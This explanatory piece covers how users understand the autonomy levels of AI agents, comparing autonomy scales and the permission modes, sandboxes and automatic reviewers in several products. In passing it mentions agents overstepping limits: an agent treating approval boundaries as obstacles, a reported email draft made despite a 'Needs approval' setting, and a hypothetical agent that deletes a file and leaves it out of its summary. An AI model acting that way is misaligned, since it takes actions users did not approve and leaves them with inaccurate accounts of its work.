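# How users perceive and understand the autonomy level of deployed AI agents

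## What is an agent's autonomy level, and what does it take to understand it?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a user's goal over several steps by acting on files, accounts, websites or other software. For example, a chatbot can suggest a better way to arrange a folder, but an agent can move the files itself. An agent's autonomy level is how far its designers have it act without the user's involvement. Many agents let the user adjust this level, so the same agent may ask before every change in one session and make many changes without asking in another. A user who is mistaken about the level may wait for the agent to ask before acting when it won't, or leave because they believe it will do nothing until they return.

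The word "agent" gives users little idea of what to expect from a system. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers and companies use the term and found no widely accepted definition. They note that OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Under either definition, a particular agent might or might not ask before deleting something.

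### Tools, prompts and boundaries

An agent acts through tools, which are functions its model can call to do things such as read a file, send an email, or run a command on the computer. Before a tool runs, the software around the model can pause the action and show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve or refuse that one action. A permission mode is a named product setting that determines which actions need the user's approval. Under an auto-approve setting, actions go ahead without a prompt.

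Approval requests sometimes go to an automatic reviewer, an AI model that decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead. OpenAI offers one for its coding agent Codex, which weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action. OpenAI makes the reviewer a separate agent because the main one is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. With a reviewer, the user sees fewer prompts, and an action can pass a check that the user never knew about.

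A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, programs or networks an agent can reach. OpenAI describes it as one of two layers in Codex. The sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask the user. The two can vary separately. For example, an agent that never asks may be able to write only to a scratch folder, while one that asks before every command may be able to reach the whole disk once the user approves. The approval policy can also depend on the sandbox. Under one common policy that OpenAI documents, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. An absence of approval requests may therefore mean that the agent is working inside a tight boundary, or that it has no boundary and nobody is checking its actions.

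An agent may also ask a question to get information rather than permission. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI models should ask before acting, has models choose among four responses to a proposed action: go ahead, ask for authorisation, request missing information, or refuse. An agent that stops to ask which date format to use in file names is requesting information. The user can't tell from that question whether the agent will ask before deleting a file, but many such small questions could easily make the agent seem cautious.

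### Autonomy, capability and agency

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without user involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision, divide it into five levels, and distinguish it from two things that people often confuse with it.

Autonomy is distinct from capability, which is how well an agent performs, usually on benchmark tests. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Autonomy is also distinct from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Feng and colleagues use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action. An AI agent's agency depends largely on its tools. They compare two agents to show the difference. The first can use a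 calculator but can't browse the web. It has low agency but high autonomy, because it runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision. The second has higher agency because it has many tools, but lower autonomy because it is designed to ask for the user's feedback as it works. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on system design for regulated settings, makes the same distinction and treats the two as independent dimensions.

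The separation is sound as a definition, but the three are related in practice, and Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. Some evidence suggests that capability is not the only influence. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in a single turn, and found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in just over three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that each new model should have produced a jump if capability alone were responsible. The company suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product also improved. Turn length is an indirect measure of autonomy, though, because it records how long the agent worked and not what it could do unasked.

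Users may mistakenly infer an agent's autonomy from its skill or its access. An agent that does skilled work won't necessarily act alone, and it may not ask before using the accounts it is connected to, even if there are many. Access does affect how much damage an agent can do if it never asks. A calculator agent can do little, while an agent with access to email and payments could do much more.

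### Configured, effective and perceived levels

Feng and colleagues' definition concerns what an agent's designers intend, but a user has to deal with what the agent does. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes behaviour as depending on four layers working together: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its actions), the tools and the environment. A permission setting is only part of that arrangement, so this reference distinguishes three levels, using its own names rather than established terms.

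The configured level is the autonomy level the product's documentation gives for the chosen setting. The effective level is what the agent actually does without asking, which depends on the setting, how often the model tends to ask, and the access it has. The perceived level is what the user believes the agent will do without asking.

An agent's effective autonomy level can be lower or higher than its configured one. For example, when a setting lets an agent edit files without asking, one model may still stop to check before a large change, while another may proceed without asking. An agent without write access cannot edit files even with this setting on.

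A user can be wrong about an agent's autonomy level in three ways. The simplest is to misread a setting. Claude Code has a mode called "accept edits", which, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, also auto-approves common commands that move and delete files inside the working folder. A user who thinks "edits" means only changes to the text of a file misunderstands a setting that works as documented. The perceived level differs from the configured level, and reading the manual would correct the mistake.

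A user can also read a label correctly and still misunderstand what the agent will do, because the label itself is wrong. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval". They reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026. They think an automatic reviewer approved the draft, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval, but the product is closed, so this explanation remains an inference.

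A user can also rely on an agent that does not keep to its setting. This is a particular danger with what Michael and Roesner categorize as permission systems with no known enforcement, which depend on the agent's best effort to comply. A limit can also lapse. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic reviewer checks actions and will block a push to a shared code repository if the user has typed "don't push". But Anthropic warns that the software does not store this instruction as a rule, and that it can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation.

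These errors need different remedies. Better wording helps a user who misread a setting, but it doesn't stop an agent from ignoring a limit the user understood. A user can also be right by luck. If someone who has never opened the settings assumes that the agent always asks for permission, nothing will correct that assumption as long as the model happens to be cautious.

### One request under three settings

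Suppose a user tells the same agent to "tidy this project folder" three times, with the same starting files but a different setting each time. The folder holds sixty files, including several drafts of a report, some duplicate photographs and an old budget spreadsheet that exists nowhere else. The agent can list, read, move, rename and delete files. It plans to sort the files into new subfolders, rename the drafts by date, and delete the duplicates and the spreadsheet, which looks obsolete.

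| Setting | What the user sees | What can happen unseen | Last chance to stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask always | A permission prompt before each change | Reading of files; side effects of a command that the user approves without following it | The prompt for that change |
| Ask for some | Prompts for the actions that the rule covers, and perhaps a running log of the others | Every change that the rule exempts, which may include deletion | The prompt, if there is one; otherwise interrupting the agent before it reaches that change |
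| Act, then report | A summary at the end | Every change while the agent works, and any change that the summary omits | Interrupting the agent before it reaches that change; after that the user can only try to undo it |

Under ask-always, the agent prompts the user separately before deleting the spreadsheet, and the user can refuse. The agent may still take some actions without asking, however. Even in the Claude Code mode that asks most, Anthropic lets the agent read files in the working folder without approval, so a model could read the budget figures before the first prompt appears. Sixty files may also mean sixty prompts, and Michael and Roesner point to earlier research in which people often granted too much when prompts overwhelmed them. If the prompt about the spreadsheet came forty-third, the user might approve the deletion without reading it.

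Under ask-for-some, what an agent can do without asking depends on the rule that triggers a prompt. Some rules are based on location. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a deployed system in which coding agents help run scientific workflows, agents can by default edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt. Writes anywhere else in the home directory always require one, because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. Such a rule protects the rest of the disk, but if the product counts deletion as an edit, the agent can delete a spreadsheet inside the permitted directories without asking. Other rules are based on the kind of action, so an agent might move and rename files freely but need the user's approval to delete the spreadsheet. Both arrangements fit the description "asks for some things", and a user who has seen two prompts knows that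 the agent sometimes asks, but not which actions trigger a prompt. With an automatic reviewer, the request to delete might go to a second model and never reach the user.

Under act-then-report, the user comes back to a summary like "sorted 60 files into five folders and removed redundant items". The spreadsheet is one of the "redundant items", but the summary doesn't name it. The user can restore the file if the folder has a backup and they notice that the file is gone. If the summary had left out the removals, the agent would have reported the moves but deleted the spreadsheet silently, in the same run and under the same setting.

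The instruction to "tidy" does not settle whether the deletion was allowed, because tidying may or may not include throwing things away. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants considered a similar case, in which an assistant decides to tidy up by permanently deleting an old record that its user never asked it to touch. They chose whether the assistant should do this automatically, ask first, or never do it. Their answers show what people want from an assistant, which may be quite different from what they expect a given assistant to do.

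### What counts as understanding

Here, a user understands an agent's autonomy level if they can predict whether the agent will ask before taking a given action, act and report it, or act silently, and whether they can stop it. The prediction has to be about particular actions because an agent can treat a rename and a deletion differently under the same setting. It also has to match the effective level, so a user who quotes the documentation correctly can still predict wrongly, through no fault of their own, if the product behaves differently.

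Suppose an agent in the ask-for-some setting moves files without asking, asks before deleting them, and stops between moves when told to. By this standard, a user who expects that behavior understands the setting, even if they have forgotten its name. A user who knows the name but expects the agent to ask before every rename does not understand it. Understanding the setting doesn't require knowing how the model works.

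A user's understanding of an agent's autonomy level is separate from what they want and what they have authorised. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user actually asked for. What the user believes the agent will do should be kept separate from both. For example, a user may want a prompt before any deletion and have asked only for some sorting, but have chosen a setting that allows deletions without a prompt. This user understands the agent's autonomy in this respect if they know that it will not stop to ask before deleting.

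The definition includes whether the user can stop the action because a correct prediction is most useful while there is still time to act on it. The practitioners in the same study also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Undoing an action is a weaker safeguard than stopping it, because the user needs a surviving copy and has to know that something changed. The study also found that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see, so in the folder example the unprompted deletion is the hardest action to learn about.

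Users can predict some approval requests more confidently than others. If the software enforces a fixed rule that deletions need approval, a user can expect a prompt every time. If a model decides case by case, the agent may ask before an action once and take the same action without asking the next time, so the user's most accurate prediction may be that it will probably not ask.

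## How do scales of autonomy describe agents, and where do their levels blur?

Researchers have published several scales of autonomy, and the best known is almost fifty years old. Even if every agent were labelled with a level from one of these scales, a user could not reliably tell from the label whether the agent would ask before acting, because neighbouring levels can look the same on the screen and one agent can be at several levels at once.

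### A ten-level scale from undersea robotics

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control such vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms, from a distance. Much of this work concerned supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, monitors, and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. In one system of the period, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, then press one button to have the computer repeat them and another to stop the arm. The designer of such a system has to decide how much the computer does before the operator has a say, and the scale lists the options.

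The original table was three pages long. Most people know the condensed version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). That version runs from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer does everything.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and every action |
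| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Deciding whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person objects within a set time | Vetoing it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
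| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Reading whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Up to level 6, each step changes what the person has to decide or can still prevent. From level 7 upwards, the computer always chooses the action and carries it out. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, and at level 10 the person has no role.

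This makes the upper levels hard for users to tell apart. Suppose an agent has deleted a file and the user has received no message about it. At level 8, the agent would have told the user if asked. At level 9, it decided not to tell them, and at level 10 it would never have told them. The user sees the same screen in all three cases, and would also see it if the agent had deleted nothing.

A single run of the folder-tidying agent can fall under more than one level. Under the act-then-report setting, the agent is at level 7 if its summary lists every change. If the summary leaves out deletions, the agent is still at level 7 for the files it moved, but at level 8, 9 or 10 for the spreadsheet it deleted. Level 6 can also become level 7 in practice, because a user who has gone to lunch can't use a ten-second veto.

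### Four functions instead of one

A single number also leaves out what the machine does before it decides. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that the ten levels mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out. They divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can have a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, because they held that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace it.

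The folder agent acquires information by listing and reading the files, and analyses it by working out which photographs are duplicates. It then decides which copies to delete, and deletes them. Under the ask-always setting, it performs the first three functions on its own and stops to ask only before the fourth, so "ask always" describes only one of the four.

The division also shows that a permission prompt gives the user control over the agent's action but not over the analysis behind it. A user who approves the deletion of a duplicate photograph relies on a comparison they probably haven't seen. If the agent compared only the file names, it may be about to delete a different picture, and the prompt will look the same as it would after a sound comparison.

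### Scales built for AI agents

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user instead of the machine. Each of its five levels, L1 to L5, corresponds to a role the user can take, and each role needs different controls.

| Level and user's role | Who plans and does the work | Controls the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user, with help from the agent on request | Full control of the workflow; a way to call on the agent and to accept or reject its suggestions |
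| L2, collaborator | Both, each taking some of the tasks | Editing the plan directly; assigning tasks; seeing progress; changing the agent's output; taking over its work at any time |
| L3, consultant | The agent, with advice from the user | Commenting on the plan and the results; pausing the agent; asking it to change or redo a step |
| L4, approver | The agent, which contacts the user only when it cannot go on alone | Choosing beforehand which actions need approval; approving or rejecting; supplying passwords |
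| L5, observer | The agent | An activity log; an emergency off-switch |

One hypothetical example shows the same agent handling the same request at different levels, with no change to its model, tools or computer. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At L1, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At L2, the agent reads and summarises reports the user gives it, while the user does the data analysis. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. At L4, the agent asks for a password when it finds a login screen, but decides on its own to skip other articles it can't open. At L5, it delivers a finished report with its own code and charts.

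Both the number and the kind of controls change between levels. A user who moves from a collaborator-level agent to a consultant-level one may lose the ability to take over the work directly and have to send messages instead. Someone who expects to be able to take over would discover the change only when the agent goes wrong and they try to step in.

The level names are also easy to misread. "Operator" is the user's role at L1, but Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, at L2. They based their example systems on public releases and demos as of June 2025, so a placement may not hold for later versions of a product.

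The word "consultant" refers to the AI in one scale and to the user in another. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a framework for tracking progress towards general AI, names its autonomy levels after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Its consultant is an AI that takes on substantial work only when a person calls on it. In the five-role scale, the consultant is the user, so "a consultant-level agent" could also mean one that plans and works for long stretches by itself.

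Even the meaning of "fully autonomous" depends on the scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user of an L5 agent can read its log and switch it off. On the older scale, that agent is closer to level 8, where the person can find out what the system did by asking, than to level 10.

Other scales treat autonomy as a capacity instead. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe it as how far a system can act without outside direction or control. Lassiter and Bent likewise describe it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. In their compendium of ways to evaluate agents, it is one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (the ability to stay consistent over time).

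Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish two everyday senses of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do a good deal alone, but a large team of NASA engineers directed them closely because a failure would have been so costly. The opposite case is a machine left to direct itself in a situation it can't handle.

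A user who wonders whether an agent will ask before acting is wondering about its self-directedness. A scale of capacity measures whether the agent could work without the user, which is useful to know but doesn't answer that question. The five roles come closer to answering it because they describe what the designers left for the user to do.

### Where neighbouring levels look alike

Suppose an agent displays a four-step plan to search the literature, read six papers closely, update the user's dataset, and write the report. At L3, the agent waits for comments and revises the plan in response. At L4, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the agent shows the plan only for transparency and then goes ahead. The two plans can be identical word for word, so users cannot tell the level from the display.

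Users can mistake an L4 agent for an L3 one, or the reverse. A user who thinks an L4 agent is L3 may notice that the third step of its plan will overwrite the dataset and start writing an objection while the agent continues towards that step. A user who thinks an L3 agent is L4 may glance at the plan, leave, and return an hour later to find the agent still waiting. The first mistake is worse because it can destroy data. Seeing a plan rules out only L1, since L2 agents also draft plans for the user to edit and L5 agents draft them for their own use.

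An agent's questions are no better a guide to its level. Agents at L2, L3 and L4 all turn to the user when they need a password, so that request fits three of the five levels. The wording of a question sometimes helps. Before writing the report, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants in it, while an L4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks for confirmation. But a user would have to know the scale well to learn anything from that difference, and an L3 agent could just as easily phrase its question as a proposal.

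Counting messages can also mislead, because agents at both ends of the scale are often quiet. Feng and colleagues expect communication to be most frequent at L2, where user and agent share the work. An L1 agent may stay quiet for long periods until the user calls on it, and an L5 agent stays quiet because it needs nothing from the user.

The boundary between L4 and L5 depends largely on what counts as a "consequential action", because an L4 agent gets the user's sign-off on those actions. Feng and colleagues list it as an open question how an agent could reliably identify them. In their example, the user asks for a prompt at every login screen, which software can recognise fairly easily. Consequences are harder to recognise because they depend on facts outside the action. Renaming a draft, for example, is trivial unless a colleague's document links to the old name. The agent may not know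 such facts, and the user may not think to mention them.

Two people can agree that an agent "asks before consequential actions" but expect it to ask about different actions. The developer may have had payments and deletions in mind, while the user also counts any change to a shared file. If the model decides case by case which actions are consequential, the agent asks according to the model's classification, which may differ from what either person expects. An agent that rarely classifies an action as consequential behaves almost like an L5 agent, though it may occasionally interrupt the user.

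### One agent at several levels

Many agents would not fit a single level even if every boundary were sharp. For example, a coding agent might read and edit files freely but ask before running a command. It might also keep a log of the files it has read, which the user can open, and display each edit after making it. The table places these three activities on both scales.

| Activity | Ten-level scale | Five user roles |
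|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 8: acts, and the user can find out by looking | L5, observer |
| Editing a file | 7: acts, then reports | L5, observer |
| Running a command | 5: acts if the user approves | L4, approver |

On the ten-level scale, the agent is at levels 5, 7 and 8 within the same minute, and no way of combining these into one number describes it accurately. Their average is between 6 and 7, but level 6 means that the user gets a limited time to veto each action, and this agent never offers that. Using the lowest level, 5, would imply that the agent gets approval before it acts, but it makes every edit without approval. Using the highest, 8, would suggest that the user only learns of actions afterwards, which is false of every command.

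The four-function model narrows down the problem but doesn't solve it. The agent gathers information, analyses it and decides with little or no involvement from the user, so its level is high for those three functions. Its level varies within the fourth function, acting, which includes both editing a file and running a command. To capture this, the model would need a separate level for each kind of action.

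The five roles seem to fit the agent better, because L4 describes it reasonably well as a whole. The user approves some actions and the agent handles the rest. L5 doesn't fit, since the user of an L5 agent can give no input. But the user can't tell from the L4 label which actions the agent will ask about, and that is what they most need to know. L4 covers both an agent that asks before running commands but edits freely and one that does the reverse, provided that each otherwise leaves the user alone.

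The label may not fit a whole session, because the user's role can change while the permission rule stays the same. If the user opens a file and rewrites the agent's work while the agent is busy elsewhere, they are using a collaborator's control. If the agent stops to ask for comments on its plan, the user becomes a consultant.

The categories also overlap in what they allow. An agent that must ask before running a command to delete a file may be allowed to erase the file's contents by editing it, without asking. The user's loss is much the same either way, so users who judge by the size of the harm, as most people probably would, will expect a prompt in both cases.

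### Assigning a level by the help an agent needs

A test might establish an agent's autonomy level when its display and label don't. Feng and colleagues reject two easier methods, benchmarks and code inspection. They argue that benchmarks measure capability, not autonomy. Inspecting the agent's code takes few resources and carries little risk, but it misses how the agent and its user interact.

They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a threshold for success, and has a person or another AI agent act as the user. In the first round the agent works without help, and if it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, the evaluator classes it as L5. If it falls short, the user starts approving and rejecting its proposals, as an L4 user would. If that isn't enough, the user adds the kind of advice that belongs to L3, and so on down the scale. The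 user records every kind of involvement, and the agent's level is the one at which it first succeeds. An L1 agent would need five rounds, so to save money an evaluator can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there. They only sketch this proposal and report no trial of it.

The test works well in some cases, such as when a capable agent is set to wait for approval before each command. With nobody there to answer, the agent stalls and fails the first round. It passes once the user starts approving commands, so the evaluator classes it as L4, as its designers intended.

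In other cases, the level depends on the agent's skill rather than its design. Suppose an agent scores 70 per cent alone, 85 per cent when the user approves or rejects its proposals, and 95 per cent when the user also gives advice. It is L5 if the threshold is 65 per cent, L4 at 80 per cent, and L3 at 90 per cent. Its settings and how often it asks the user are the same in each case. A better model could also raise the agent from L3 to L5 without changing what it may do on its own.

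The most worrying case is a weak agent that never asks for guidance. It fails alone but passes once the user volunteers advice, so it receives the label L3. A user who trusts that label will expect the agent to consult them, but it will carry on by itself and repeat its mistakes from the first round. Conversely, a strong agent that normally invites comments on its plan, but goes ahead if none arrive, would pass the first round and wrongly count as L5.

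The difficulty arises because the proposal conflates the involvement an agent requests with the involvement it needs. Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure requested involvement, but their procedure finds the least involvement the agent needs to succeed. These can differ, since an agent can need a lot of help without requesting any. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, need concerns self-sufficiency, while requests are closer to self-directedness.

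An evaluator could fix much of this by adding to the records the procedure already produces. The user logs each time they step in, so they could also note whether the agent had asked them to and what it did in the meantime. Such a log could show, for example, that the agent asked before nine out of ten commands but before none of its edits. That is closer to what a user wants to know than a level is, though it would apply only to the settings and kinds of task tested.

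### The dispute over whether levels are useful

Some researchers would abandon levels altogether. In a 2012 report, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. The task force's members, who included retired senior officers, technologists and academics, agreed unanimously that the definitions had no bearing on the real problems, successes or missed opportunities in military use of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote partly in response to this report.

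Bradshaw and colleagues quote the Board's reasons, which concern how people had come to read Sheridan's scale. Readers took it to mean that a vehicle operates at one level, that the levels are discrete, and that developers work up through them in order of difficulty. In practice, according to the Board, a mission consists of many functions that change over time and often run at the same time, and each can be divided differently between person and computer. The same is true of the coding agent that edits freely but asks before running commands.

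Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that the levels don't form a consistent order, because it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous, and because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. They add that autonomy depends on the situation. Their example is a household thermostat, which works well on its own in a house but would be inadequate as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They also argue that levels encourage people to see work as a sequence of separate steps when much of it happens simultaneously, treat very different kinds of work as equivalent, and neglect teamwork. Finally, they say that levels give designers too little guidance and do nothing to make a machine understandable.

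Some of these objections apply less to the newer scales. A scale built around the user's role largely avoids Bradshaw and colleagues' criticism that levels are not centred on people. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a matter of design, so they also avoid mixing the two senses of the word, at least until the evaluation. The objection that one system operates at several levels at once still applies to any scale that gives a whole agent one number.

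One can reasonably reply that critics of the levels are attacking a use their inventors never intended. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Even the Board accepted that the levels had served to describe what was happening in a system, but it objected to using them as a plan for development.

Designers have also kept using levels. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, lists levels of automation from high to low, and carmakers and regulators use a similar scale for driving automation. This adoption shows that people find levels convenient to refer to, but not that levels lead to better designs. Feng and colleagues argue more specifically that choosing a level forces a developer to decide how much to involve the user, instead of letting autonomy grow along with capability,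 and helps the developer see the design problems particular to that level. At L4, for instance, the developer has to think about how to stop users from approving everything without looking. Feng and colleagues also want levels to help developers tell one another how their agents behave, through certificates issued by an outside body.

The evidence supports levels less well as predictors of behaviour. Under Parasuraman's framework, designers choose levels partly by their effects on human performance, so it matters whether those effects appear. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, agree with him that the existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They write that the result is a frustrating discrepancy between what the models predict and what happens in real life. This counts against the claim that a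 given level will produce a given behaviour in the user, but not against the simpler claim that asking first differs from reporting afterwards and that it helps to have words for both.

Levels are most defensible when each describes one kind of action. A user who is told only "This agent is at L4" has to guess how it handles edits, commands and deletions. "It reads files without telling you, shows you each edit after making it, and waits for your approval before running a command" uses three levels of the old scale without naming them. This description is longer than a number, and the designer would have to revise it whenever the rules change, but a user could check every part of it against what the agent does.

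## What autonomy settings do deployed agents offer, and do they behave as labelled?

Product menus usually offer a few short names, such as "Auto" or "Ask for approval", and leave the details of how the agent treats each kind of action to the documentation. Such settings are now common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs and 16 let people configure what it can reach. Makers often rename and rearrange their settings, so a description of them may be accurate for only a few months.

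### Claude Code's six modes

Claude Code runs in a terminal, a code editor or a desktop app. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* page listed the same six modes in September and November 2026. In the terminal, users switch modes with a key combination, and a status bar shows the current one.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Who decides | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user | "manual mode on"; a prompt before most edits, commands and network use |
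| Accept edits | Reading; editing, moving and deleting files in the working folder | A fixed rule for those actions; the user for the rest | "accept edits on"; prompts for most other commands |
| Plan | Reading; commands that explore the project, if an automatic reviewer allows them | The reviewer for commands; the user for the plan | "plan mode on"; a finished plan and a choice of how to proceed |
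| Auto | Almost everything that the reviewer does not block | Fixed rules for reading and for edits in the working folder; the reviewer for most of the rest | "auto mode on"; a notification when the reviewer blocks an action |
| Don't ask | Reading; whatever the user has approved in advance | A fixed rule, which refuses everything else | "don't ask on"; no prompts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody, apart from a short list of exceptions | "bypass permissions on"; hardly any prompts |

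These modes don't run in order from less to more autonomy. In accept-edits mode, the agent can delete the folder example's budget spreadsheet without a prompt. In auto mode, which sounds more permissive, the deletion goes to the automatic reviewer, which by default should block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A user who switched from auto to accept-edits to be more careful would make the spreadsheet less safe.

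The label also leaves out other settings that affect when the agent asks for approval. Users can approve particular tools in advance. They can also combine Manual mode with a sandbox and let commands run inside it without a prompt, as Anthropic suggests for people who want fewer interruptions but no automatic reviewer. The status bar then reads "manual mode on" even though many commands run without approval prompts. Prompts can also appear in auto mode, for example the first time the agent reads a file outside the working folder or after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row.

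Approving a plan can also change the mode. When the agent presents a finished plan, the option "Yes, and use auto mode" accepts the plan and immediately switches the session to auto mode. The key combination for switching modes normally takes the user out of plan mode, but while a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. A user who presses it to back out therefore tells the agent to start editing.

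Many users never choose a mode, so the starting mode matters a good deal. When auto mode was new, users had to switch it on themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By September 2026, terminal sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, while those on Enterprise plans still started in Manual. By November, auto mode was the starting mode on every plan. A software update could therefore move a user who had never opened the settings from approving each edit to approving almost nothing.

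Anthropic announces the change with a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode because of it. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session. In the code editor VS Code, it stays until the user dismisses it. People who had already chosen a different starting mode keep it. The naming is unhelpful, though, because a user who writes "default" in the configuration files gets Manual mode, which most sessions no longer start in.

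### Codex: a boundary and a rule for crossing it

Each entry in Codex's desktop menu sets both the sandbox and the approval policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its "Permissions" page, described three entries. The command-line version allows more combinations, and the last two rows of the table come from the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Setting | What runs without asking the user | Who decides | What the screen shows |
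|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Reading, editing and routine commands inside the workspace | The user, when the agent needs the internet or files elsewhere | The mode's name below the message box; a request at the boundary |
| Approve for me | The same, plus any step across the boundary that the reviewer allows | An automatic reviewer at the boundary | Review items with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", sometimes with a risk level |
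| Full access | Editing any file on the computer; commands with network access | Nobody | The mode's name; a warning of elevated risk in the settings |
| Read-only, ask on request | Reading | The user | A request before any edit, command or network use |
| Read-only, never ask | Reading | A fixed rule: the agent can do nothing else | No requests |

Changing the approval setting alone does not change the workspace boundary. "Ask for approval" and "Approve for me" have the same workspace and differ only in the reviewer. "Full access" removes both the boundary and the approval requests. "Approve for me" and "Full access" can feel alike because neither interrupts the user much, but only "Approve for me" checks attempts to leave the workspace.

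Users can also reduce interruptions by widening the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends this when too many mundane actions go to the automatic reviewer. It advises users to fix the boundary first, for instance by adding a scratch folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve routine requests. This is sensible security advice, since a narrow boundary is more predictable than a reviewer's judgement. But OpenAI also explains that actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review, so the agent no longer asks for approval in any folder the user adds.

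The autonomy level can also depend on the folder. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, a system that keeps earlier copies of files. If it is, Codex recommends free editing inside the workspace, and otherwise it recommends read-only access. A user who followed the recommendation would be asked before the agent deleted the spreadsheet from the folder of reports and photographs, but probably not before it deleted a file in a software project. The distinction makes sense because version-controlled files are easier to restore, but a user who learned what to expect in one folder would expect the wrong behavior in the other.

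### Agents that use websites and accounts

Coding agents mostly act on files and commands, browser agents on websites, and general-purpose chatbots on whatever accounts the user connects, so their settings are divided up differently. The table covers Claude in Chrome, based on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (August 2026), and connected apps in ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* (September 2026).

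| Setting | What runs without asking the user | Who decides | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome: Manually approve | In the older side panel, most steps of an approved plan; in the newer one, nothing, unless the user has allowed a whole website | The user | A plan to approve, or a request before each action |
| Chrome: Automatically approve | Whatever the safety check lets through | An automatic reviewer, which sometimes refers the question to the user | Fewer requests |
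| Chrome: Skip all approvals | Almost everything | Nobody | Hardly any requests |
| ChatGPT: Always ask | Nothing | The user | A card that describes the app and the proposed action |
| ChatGPT: Allow read actions | Reading from the connected account | A fixed rule for reading; the user for changes | A card before a change |
| ChatGPT: Allow low-risk actions | Actions that ChatGPT rates as low-risk | ChatGPT's risk assessment; the user for some of the rest | A card for some riskier actions; a refusal of others |
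| ChatGPT: Allow all actions | All supported actions | Nobody, in the ordinary case | No cards, in the ordinary case |

The "Manually approve" setting in Chrome works differently in the older and newer side panels. In the older panel, the agent draws up a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, the agent can take several steps independently within it, but it still asks before sensitive ones such as downloading a file. In the newer panel, there is no plan, and the agent asks before each action.

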